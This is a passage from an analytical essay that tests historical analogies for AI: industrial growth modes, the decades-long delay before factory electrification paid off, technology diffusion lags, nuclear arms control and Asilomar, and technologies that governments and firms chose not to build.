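Ding says he chose the industrial revolutions because people were already using them to argue about AI. China's president, Xi Jinping, had called AI part of a fourth industrial revolution. This is a fair test of the argument because it uses the cases its supporters prefer. Ding's later book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), adds the case of Japan, which led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States. Including a failure makes his sample better than one made up only of rising powers.

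Three revolutions are a very small sample, and Ding's explanation is hard to separate from others. The United States, for example, also had a huge domestic market and plentiful coal and iron. But unlike many people who draw analogies, Ding names a mechanism, training and connecting engineers, that others can look for elsewhere.

Ding expects that if AI behaves like earlier general-purpose technologies, its effect on national productivity may not appear for four decades. That delay would give governments time to respond to a shift in economic power. The forecast is much less useful for judging dangers from a single powerful system, which could cause harm without first spreading through the economy.

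### Farming and industry as growth modes

Some forecasters expect AI to change the rate of economic growth itself. Telegraph cables and lasers are poor precedents for that, however good the data on them. Only two past changes are similar in kind: the turn to farming, which began more than 10,000 years ago, and the Industrial Revolution. The evidence for these closer precedents is worse. For example, nobody kept economic records when people began to sow grain.

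The economist Robin Hanson used both in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three modes of growth, each with its own doubling time. In one version of the fit, the figures were these:

| Mode | Time for world output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
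| Farming | 909 years | About 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 144 times |

If a third transition brought a similar speed-up, output would double every 9 to 16 days. Each earlier mode of growth multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next one took over, so Hanson suggested that a new mode might appear within a century. The evidence is weak, as he said, because there are only two transitions to generalise from.

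The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years needs particular care because it implies growth of almost 12 per cent a year, which the world economy has never sustained. It comes from a version of the model in which the world is still passing from farming to industry. When Hanson fitted the data with a simpler sum of exponentials, the latest doubling time was about 15 years. Using that figure, the speed-up from farming to industry falls to about 61 times, and a third transition of that size would make output double every three months. That would still transform the world, but the choice of curve makes the forecast growth six to ten times slower.

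In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, mainly disputed a related claim, that growth has sped up smoothly as the economy has become larger. He argued that population figures for most of the period before modern times are little better than guesses. Early output figures are worse, because researchers generally get them by multiplying a guessed population by a guessed income per person. Hanson's curves are based on the same kind of figures.

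Garfinkel's criticism still allows for a very large speed-up in growth, but it casts doubt on the exact ratios between growth rates, and Hanson's forecast of a doubling time depends on those ratios. A common estimate has the world's population growing from about 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1, which means doubling about every 1,850 years. If the first number is ten times too high, the doubling time becomes about 1,150 years. If it is ten times too low, the doubling time is about 4,800 years. On any of these figures, growth was far slower than in the industrial era.

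Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy replied differently in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). For much of history, he argues, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that could do human work might restore it, because people could turn extra output directly into more AI workers. This argument depends more on a good theory of growth than on accurate figures for 5000 BC. It would fail if some essential part of research or production could not be automated.

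Farming has one advantage over industry as a precedent, because people took it up independently in several parts of the world, including the Middle East, China and Mexico, which gives us more than one original case. At many sites, early farmers' skeletons show worse health than those of the hunters before them, which looks like a much older version of Engels' pause. But *The Osteological Paradox* (James Wood and colleagues, 1992) warned that skeletons are a selected sample. Illness can take time to mark bone, so a damaged skeleton may belong to someone who survived for a while, and an unmarked one to someone who died quickly.

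### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the commentator James Pethokoukis, usually an optimist about technology, wrote in the *Washington Post* that the long wait for higher wages during the Industrial Revolution had fuelled years of social unrest. He feared that politicians facing the same delay with AI would slow innovation. Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation replied in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) that the wait is at best contested. He cited evidence of large material gains after 1820 and of a fairly stable labour share from 1820 to 1870.

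Those dates leave out most of the years in which Allen found no wage growth. Atkinson also attributes the phrase to Engels and treats that as a reason to distrust it, but the phrase is Allen's. Atkinson's best point, taken from Crafts' research, is that productivity grew too slowly to make anyone rich quickly. This weakens the claim that factory owners took all the gains, but it is less reassuring about AI, which Atkinson hopes will raise productivity much faster.

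Others use the comparison more narrowly. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, uses the Industrial Revolution to discuss how work is reorganised, nuclear technology to discuss risk, and fifty years of computing to discuss continuity. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) uses the start of the Industrial Revolution to illustrate how far ahead people can prepare. People then could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like, but could hardly have planned for computers.

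Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that AI could have effects unlike those of earlier automation, because it automates mental work and can spread worldwide. Brianna Rosen, who directs a cyber policy programme at Oxford and once worked at the White House National Security Council, considers past technological revolutions poor guides to AI's speed and scale, according to Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*. The article says such comparisons give people a false sense of security by making it feel as if society already knows how to cope.

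This is a fair criticism of anyone who argues that AI will work out because industry did. It doesn't apply to Frey or Pethokoukis, who use the same history as a warning. Rosen's point about speed is more important. British output per worker grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year in the six decades before 1830, and Parliament still took until 1833 to appoint factory inspectors. If AI moves much faster, governments will have less time to react, and early preparation will matter more. Judging whether it will move faster requires evidence about AI itself, which British wages don't provide.

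## Electric power in factories and the delay between invention and effect

Steam did little for British productivity before 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Similarly, American factories had used electric power for almost four decades before it brought large gains. People who expect AI to change the economy gradually often cite the delay with electricity. The example comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), in which the economic historian Paul David compared computers with dynamos, machines that generate electric current.

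Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan introduced the light bulb in 1879, and Edison's central power stations in New York and London followed in the early 1880s. Yet in 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes used electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50 per cent. David pointed out that someone judging electricity in 1900 was about as many years from Edison's first lamp as his own readers were from the first microprocessor, so it was too early to dismiss computers.

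### One engine, then many motors

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed the switch to electric power from the accounts of engineers who saw it. Before the switch, a typical factory had a single steam engine or water wheel, which turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were working, and if the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not that suited the order of the work.

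Factories probably began using electric motors in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the same shafts, belts and floor layout. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The motor let the mill draw power from a dam upriver. Motors also saved money where a firm needed only a little power, because small steam engines wasted fuel.

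In the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. At General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, 43 motors turned about a mile of shafting, according to Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. One workshop could now shut down without stopping the others. Eventually manufacturers put a motor on each machine and removed the shafts. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, in a lighter building that no longer had to support heavy shafting.

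Devine's figures show how long this took and when output per hour of work responded:

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Steam's share | Rise in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% | 78% | 27% |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 72% |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors' share of factory power rose from a twentieth to more than half, yet productivity grew no faster than before. The large gain came in the 1920s. Someone who had only counted motors would have expected the gain much too early, because much of the delay came after firms had begun buying motors in large numbers.

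David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to old factories. It did not pay to replace a plant that still worked, so owners added motors to buildings designed for steam. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914, and owners then built new factories during the investment boom of the 1920s. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, which suggests a common cause.

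The surge had other common causes besides electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had brought more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914. The war and then new laws ended it, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers now had a strong reason to get more out of each worker. Henry Ford's production methods were spreading at the same time. David and Wright think the surge happened because these changes coincided, so nobody can say how large it would have been, or when it would have come, with electricity alone.

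Britain, the next country to electrify, provides a partial check on the American case, which proves a poor guide even there. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. British firms could copy American practice, so the technology spread faster, but they gained less from it. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, grew by 1.9 per cent a year in British manufacturing between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6 per cent before the First World War. In American manufacturing it grew by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that American high schools helped by supplying workers who could learn new routines quickly.

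### A case chosen for its delay

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David was responding to that puzzle. *Computer and Dynamo*, an earlier version of his argument, addressed economists who could not understand why rapid innovation had brought such disappointing gains.

He chose electric power because he needed an important technology that had also disappointed people for decades. This was a good way to choose for his purpose, since a single case is enough to show that a long delay does not prove failure. But it can't show how long such delays usually are, or how often a disappointing technology eventually succeeds. Brunel's air-pressure railway also disappointed people from early on until it closed.

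David and Wright noted that by the late 1980s computers had spread through the American economy about as far as electric motors had spread through its factories around 1900, but they warned that such numerical matches are usually coincidences. History could justify patience with computers, but it could not show whether or when productivity would surge.

David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, still expected a long transition because a new general-purpose technology needs new buildings and equipment, skills, forms of organisation, regulations and habits of mind. Putting all of these in place typically takes decades. He accused enthusiasts of "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, because they saw the distant future more clearly than the immediate obstacles. He also thought it foolish for governments to wait passively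 for benefits that were not guaranteed.

American productivity growth did recover in the late 1990s, but it slowed again about a decade later, whereas the surge of the 1920s began an era of fast growth that lasted into the 1970s. David's analogy was therefore a good reason for patience, but anyone who used it to forecast what would follow the recovery was disappointed a second time. Even so, after David died, *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeated his figures for readers thinking about AI.

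### How typical the delay is

The *diffusion lag* of a technology is the time between its invention and its general use. Nicholas Crafts compared how much steam, electricity and information technology added to productivity growth. He found that steam's contribution was largest in the second half of the nineteenth century, after high-pressure engines had spread, and that even then it added less per year than computers did in the late 1990s. He concluded that diffusion lags had grown shorter.

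Steam, electricity and computing are weak evidence that the delay between invention and effect is getting shorter, because the trend depends on which starting dates are used. On one set of dates, the delay clearly shortened. It was more than 80 years from Watt's patent of 1769 to steam's best years, about 40 from the first central power stations to the 1920s, and about 25 from the microprocessor of 1971 to the late 1990s. But the first electronic computers date from the 1940s, and counting from then, computing took about 50 years, longer than electricity.

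*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers a much larger sample, of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The paper's 2008 version put the average at 47 years, with a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39, so individual cases varied widely. It also found that when one technology was invented ten years later than another, its average adoption delay was 4.3 years shorter. Delays were shrinking before 1950 as well as after, so the internet did not start the trend.

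This average is easy to misuse in an argument about AI. It describes when a technology arrived in a country, not when it raised productivity. American factories were using motors within about two years of Edison's first sales of electric power, and the delay David described came after that. Most of the countries in the average were also not leaders. Comin and Hobijn estimate that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. They inferred the dates from the shape of each country's growth in use, and left out about a third of the country-and-technology pairs because the results were implausible or imprecise.

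Later studies with more technologies got similar averages. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) found 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, found 41 years for 31. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, since all three studies use closely related models and much of the same data. The individual technologies are more informative:

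| Technology | Year of invention in the data | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Solar power and electric cars show that newer technologies do not always spread faster. The 4G figure counts people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it, while the electricity figure measures something closer to actual use. This difference may explain a good part of the gap between 49 years and 2 years.

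These samples also suffer from selection bias. Fink and colleagues included only technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, so inventions that never spread are missing. Samples of recent inventions also leave out the slow ones, which have not had time to spread. Suppose that in every period half of all inventions take 10 years to spread and half take 50. In 2020, a researcher would find both kinds among inventions from 1960, with an average lag of 30 years, but only the fast ones among inventions from 2000, with an average of 10. The lag would seem to have fallen by two-thirds although nothing had changed. This can't explain the fall among nineteenth-century inventions, which have all had more than a century to spread, but it makes the very short recent lags less reliable as a guide to AI.

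### The argument that there is time to adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have built the fullest case on such delays, in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A new AI method changes little by itself. Somebody has to turn it into a product, and then people and organisations have to adopt the product and rearrange their work around it.
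2. Each of these steps has its own speed limit. The later ones depend on habits, management and law, and they are slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.
3. AI's transformative effects will therefore unfold over decades, as those of electricity did.
4. Societies will have time to adapt, so governments should not plan around a sudden leap to superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that build resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover from it whatever its source. Better software security, for example, helps against both human and AI attackers. They distrust attempts to confine powerful AI to a few companies, partly because that would create single points of failure. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan reduces the advice to improving resilience and promoting diffusion. These goals conflict slightly, because a government that sped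 up diffusion would shorten the delay that is supposed to give everyone time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that diffusion also gives defenders the AI they need.

One objection to the analogy is that AI needs much less new equipment in the places where people use it. A manufacturer had to put up a new building to get the full benefit of electric motors, whereas an office worker can open a chatbot in a browser. AI does need enormous data centres, but a few companies build them for everyone else. This difference is serious if David and Wright are right that much of the delay came from old factories that were still usable. It doesn't affect the other items on David's list: skills, organisation, regulation and habits.

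AI also spreads through phones and computers that people already own, so a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that use matters more than availability. People still have to change how they work and learn what a system gets wrong. There is good evidence for this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users had used its reasoning models on a given day before the release of GPT-5, but that the share had since risen to 7 per cent. GPT-5 switched to reasoning automatically, so users no longer had to learn when to choose it. A supplier can sometimes remove an obstacle that users would otherwise take years to overcome by changing their habits.

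The most serious objection to the electricity comparison is that AI may help with its own adoption. An AI system might write the software that connects it to a firm's records, train the staff and suggest a better way to organise the work, none of which a dynamo could do. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much of the necessary knowledge comes only from trying things in real organisations, and that law and ordinary caution limit how fast a hospital or a car maker can experiment. This seems right for systems that need close supervision. It becomes weaker as systems become able to carry out whole projects, and weaker still if new firms organise themselves around AI from the start, as the builders of new factories did with electric motors in the 1920s.

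*AI is Not Normal Technology* criticises Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning rather than the speed they predict. It objects that they infer continuity with past technologies from gradual effects, and then conclude that AI is normal. Effects might well be gradual at first and then stop being gradual. The objection is fair, and the history of electricity illustrates it, since anyone extrapolating American productivity from 1899 to 1919 would have missed the faster growth of the 1920s. The paper allows that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, but for the opposite reason, that AI is so unusual that defences must not fall behind.

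### Adoption figures up to 2026

Altman said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its release. Electric light had reached 3 per cent of American homes after twenty years. This comparison supports the critics on the first stage of electrification, the long wait while companies strung wires and built power stations. AI has largely skipped that stage. However, a weekly user may ask only one question a week, so the figure shows very little about how much people's work has changed.

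Firms have been slower to adopt AI. In US Census Bureau figures that economists were citing in August 2026, 22 per cent of American firms used AI, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier on the same question. At that pace, half of all firms would be using it in under five more years, whereas motors took about 36 years from their first use in a factory to supply half of factory power. The comparison favours AI, because a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI very little, while the figures for motors measure the power they could supply. AI appears to be at an early stage in business but spreading faster than electric motors did.

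Software is a better place to look for effects on output, since programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. This looks much like the motor in the Taftville basement. One step has become much more powerful, but the steps around it, such as testing, deciding what to build and finding users, have not improved to match. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the part of the story David cared about most. Still, a 30 per cent rise in releases is a substantial gain so early, and American manufacturers waited decades for anything comparable from their motors.

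### Harms that don't wait for general use

A slow effect on productivity is weak evidence about how soon a technology can do harm. Overhead electric wires were dangerous as soon as companies put them up. In October 1889 a crowd in Manhattan watched a lineman, John Feeks, die among live wires. Electric motors then supplied well under 1 per cent of American factory power, and the productivity gains were more than thirty years away.

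Some harms grow with general use. If AI replaces clerks only as fast as firms reorganise their offices, governments can respond as jobs are lost, so early effort matters less and *r* is lower. Other harms need only one capable user, or one system that does something its makers did not intend. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers does not have to wait for the hospital to adopt it. Slow adoption by the hospital could make the harm worse if it delays the defences.

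Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny that such harms can come early, and they propose resilience partly as a response. But resilience takes preparation. Hospitals have to test their backups and replace insecure software before an attack, so it helps them little that the economy may take decades to reorganise around AI.

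## Nuclear arms control and the technologies that were never built

Backups and secure software help people live with dangerous AI systems once those systems exist. Some people would prefer that nobody, or very few, built them. Debates about whether such restraint can work usually turn to nuclear weapons, but the answer they give depends on which year is considered. The first attempt at international control, in 1946, failed, and the best-known success, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, came 22 years later.

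### The plan of 1946 and the treaty of 1968

In March 1946 a panel advising the US State Department proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments that no great power could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. Neither side gave way, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

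Writers on AI take different lessons from the Baruch Plan, according to Hatz. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviets saw it as a way to make American dominance permanent, and that no rival will accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe are more struck that leaders considered such a plan at all. They think that for a brief period, from 1944 to 1951, the shock of the bomb won a serious hearing for proposals that would normally have sounded naive. They blame the plan's failure on Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Because there was only one Baruch Plan, nobody can tell which of these would have been enough to make it fail.

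The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, though they promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire any and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

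Boudreaux and colleagues think the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share some idea of a stable balance. That reading is plausible, but it makes the treaty a much smaller success than the one Baruch wanted, which was to prevent an arms race. By 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union had well over 30,000 warheads between them, and the treaty mainly limited how many other countries could acquire them. A similar agreement on AI might limit how many companies build a dangerous system without stopping the first two.

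The plan of 1946 and the treaty of 1968 are weaker evidence than they seem for a low *r*, the share of the loss that only early effort can avert. The plan suggests that early effort achieves nothing, and the treaty suggests that later effort can succeed. But the treaty relied on work that had begun well before it. The IAEA, founded in 1957, already had inspectors. And waiting until 1968 was acceptable only because no nuclear war happened first, which looked far from certain during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

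Experts in 1946 judged that inspections alone could never be an adequate safeguard, yet the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has depended on inspections for more than fifty years. They were partly right, since Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while it was a member.

### Nuclear history in research on AI

Hatz sorts the works in the review into four problem areas, each of which draws on a different part of nuclear history:

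| Problem area | Nuclear precedent | Example of what writers propose for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a technology | Wartime secrecy and the Baruch Plan | Start safety work early, because secrecy will not buy time for it later |
| International security | Mutual assured destruction | Rivals deter each other from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the computers it needs |
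| International institutions | The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Countries limit who has advanced AI and share its benefits |
| Domestic safety rules | Regulation of nuclear power stations | Developers must show that certain risks are below a set limit |

The common objection that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon matters least for the last row, since power stations aren't weapons either. It matters most for treaties, because a country that gave up advanced AI would also lose its benefits for hospitals and factories, whereas giving up the bomb means losing only a weapon. For the same reason, most of the scholars in the review avoid calling competition over AI as a whole an arms race.

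Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, so inspectors track uranium and plutonium. Sastry and colleagues suggest tracking advanced computer chips similarly, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make them. They concede that chips give off no radiation to detect. A trained model is also a file of numbers, so a thief who copies it can run it without repeating the expensive training, whereas someone who stole a bomb design would still need uranium or plutonium.

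Hatz finds the comparison useful even where AI and nuclear weapons differ. But Hatz's review covers only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so it leaves out anyone who dropped the comparison because they found it unhelpful. The review therefore can't show how often the comparison helps, though this doesn't make the recommendations worse.

Early works on precedents for AI mostly studied the 1940s, while recent ones favour the later treaties and agencies. Hatz suspects that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can publish.

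### The Manhattan Project and Asilomar

The historians Aidinoff and Kaiser argue in *We've Been Here Before* that commentators rely too narrowly on the Manhattan Project and on a 1975 meeting of biologists at Asilomar, California. They recommend comparing several cases.

The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for controlling AI through secrecy. In spring 1939 Szilard asked physicists to stop publishing results on fission. Some refused, so he tried to persuade journals to register papers but withhold them. When papers on fission became scarce in the leading American journal, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov took this as confirmation of his suspicions and pressed his government harder to act. The project had background checks, secret sites and strict rules about who could know what, but Soviet spies still got in. In a study that Hatz reviews, Ord concludes that an AI project with similar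 security would also leak, leaving its leaders little time for safety work before rivals caught up.

Others use the project as a lesson about conscience. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* argues from it that scientists have considerable influence, and so a heavy responsibility. This fits 1946, when scientists lobbied successfully for civilian control of atomic energy, much better than it fits 1954. By then, Aidinoff and Kaiser recount, the FBI and a congressional committee had smeared the scientists' organisation, and Oppenheimer, who had led the bomb laboratory, faced a security hearing.

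At Asilomar, biologists discussed how to handle recombinant DNA (genes joined from different organisms). In 1974, some of them had called for a voluntary pause in the riskiest experiments because they feared creating bacteria that antibiotics could not kill. At the meeting, the biologists extended the pause and drew up safety rules, and the US government based its June 1976 guidelines largely on those rules. People often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern themselves.

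Aidinoff and Kaiser describe what happened next, which the usual account leaves out. On the evening the guidelines came out, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on whether Harvard and MIT should do the research. A board that included doctors and other residents met twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it failed to agree on rules. In February 1977 the city adopted rules stricter than the federal ones, including regular laboratory inspections. Cambridge then became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The usual account credits the biologists with restraint that city politicians and residents partly imposed. Asilomar is therefore weaker support for self-regulation by AI companies, and stronger support for outside oversight, than that account suggests.

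### Analogies with comfortable endings

In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues that people choose familiar analogies because the endings reassure them. Fascism lost, and the nuclear arms race ended without a nuclear war. People who compare the present with either usually leave the ending unstated, which Tooze thinks makes it more consoling. He notes that people talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima.

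If he is right, these analogies suffer from selection bias. Makrehchi, for example, lists seven upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that societies absorbed all of them. Nuclear weapons are on the list because deterrence and treaties have let ordinary life go on. But ordinary life would probably have gone on this long even if the danger were fairly high. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a decade, the chance of avoiding one for eight decades would be 92 per cent; at 10 per cent a decade, it would still be 43 per cent. Eighty years without a nuclear war therefore favour the lower estimate by only about two to one.

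Some catastrophes would also kill the people who would record them. In August 1945 the magazine editor Freda Kirchwey argued that only a powerful world authority could stop the bomb from ending humanity. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* points out that if the worst happened, probably nobody would be left to confirm she was right.

Tooze gives examples but does not count cases, and there are many counterexamples. Munich is not a comforting story, and the Baruch Plan appears in research on AI mainly as a failure. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, uses nuclear history to alarm his readers. A Chatham House paper had argued that states would need a major crisis before they coordinated on AI. He doubts that even a disaster on the scale of Hiroshima would be enough. History supports his doubt, because the states that were trying to control the bomb ten months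 after Hiroshima could not agree.

Tooze's more specific complaint is that the Manhattan Project was a government programme, whereas private investors and lenders fund much of the AI race. He repeats a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. This difference in funding is a good reason to expect AI to be harder to stop than the bomb was in 1942, and that reason holds regardless of how either effort turns out.

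### Inventions that nobody built

The atomic bomb is also a biased choice for anyone asking whether people can refuse a technology, because it is one they built. Lists of important inventions have the same bias. Suppose that governments and companies seriously consider 100 dangerous technologies, build 60 and give up on 40. If historians remember all 60 but only 4 of the others, cases of restraint will make up 4 of the 64 entries on their list, or about 6 per cent, and readers will think that people nearly always build whatever they can.

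Matthijs Maas, the legal scholar who surveyed AI analogies, makes this argument in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Failures of arms control are memorable, he says, while weapons that nobody built end up in footnotes. He has collected a good many footnotes:

- Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it stayed on the drawing board.
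- The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material.
- The United States ended its attempts to control the weather as a weapon, which dated from the Vietnam War, and treaties helped to bring this about.
- English builders left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

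It is often hard to tell why people abandoned a technology. Maas repeats the explanation that early electric cars lost to petrol cars because drivers thought petrol more masculine. But batteries also stored far less energy than a tank of petrol, which would have been a problem regardless of petrol's image. Maas recognises that many abandoned projects looked unworkable or too expensive, but he warns against assuming that a technology must have been useless because a government dropped it.

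His strongest example is the bomb. Countries undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and nine countries have the bomb now. Roughly three-quarters of the programmes ended without a weapon or, in South Africa's case, with the government dismantling its bombs. That is a surprisingly high rate of restraint, even if some of the programmes were half-hearted and others stopped because an ally offered protection.

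But if a single builder is enough to cause a disaster, the relevant rate is how often everyone holds back. If 30 countries each have a three-in-four chance of refraining and decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain is 0.75³⁰, or about 1 in 5,600. Real governments influence one another, so the true chance could be much higher, but the technology can still be built even if most countries refrain.

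### Resisted temptations

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that restraint in technology is not radical. In her view, the world forgoes nearly all the technologies it could pursue, including valuable ones. For example, American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her other examples include nuclear energy, human cloning, genetically modified food and geoengineering. She thinks the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume.

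Grace also questions whether the Cold War arms race is the right model for AI. In her simplest game, two players each decide whether to build a weapon that costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each does better by building, whatever the other does. She then adds a 50 per cent chance that building destroys everything both players have. A player who builds alone now expects to lose one unit, while neither loses anything if both hold back. But if the other player builds, a player who holds back loses ten units and one who also builds expects to lose only six, so each should do whatever the other does. On these payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, and never if it is above 90. The game shows that rivalry alone doesn't make a race rational, but Grace invented the numbers, so they don't show which of these situations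 AI resembles.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. Jeffrey Heninger studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials for the project. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa 2023) draws lessons from this work.

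This form of geoengineering would spread fine particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the earth. Korzekwa estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for $1 billion to $10 billion, which a single large country could afford. So far, restraint has held and nobody has tried it on that scale. For decades, climate scientists treated even research on it as taboo. Paul Crutzen, a respected atmospheric chemist, undid much of that restraint when he published a paper on the idea in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Opponents have continued to block outdoor experiments, partly on the ground that nobody has shown the method to be safe, though that is difficult to show without experiments.

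In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for people to catch a disease. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the loss from not using them at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives, though Korzekwa's summary gives the vaguer figure of many thousands of lives. The first covid challenge trial began only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

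The main obstacle to challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, was ethics boards. Congress had required these boards in 1974 after revelations such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated. Boards had reason to be cautious, because they would be blamed for approving a fatal trial but almost never for delaying a vaccine. Researchers still ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, so the boards' caution did not amount to a ban, but it held during a pandemic despite extraordinary pressure to relax it.

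Human reproductive cloning has seemed practically possible since 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Some infertile people wanted a genetically related child, and Grace suggests cloning could make a country more competitive. Britain banned it in 2001, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. The United States has no federal ban, so law can't fully explain why human cloning was never developed. Many people found the idea repugnant, and it was also very risky, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

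Nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned human, although a company called Clonaid claimed to have produced one in 2002. The technical obstacle has since shrunk, and in 2018 Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned two monkeys. That same year another Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, revealed that he had edited the genes of human embryos. Almost everyone condemned him and he went to prison, but only after twins had been born from the embryos. The taboo on cloning may therefore be less secure than its record suggests. The temptation to clone people is also modest, because a country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any benefit.

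### Objections to the list

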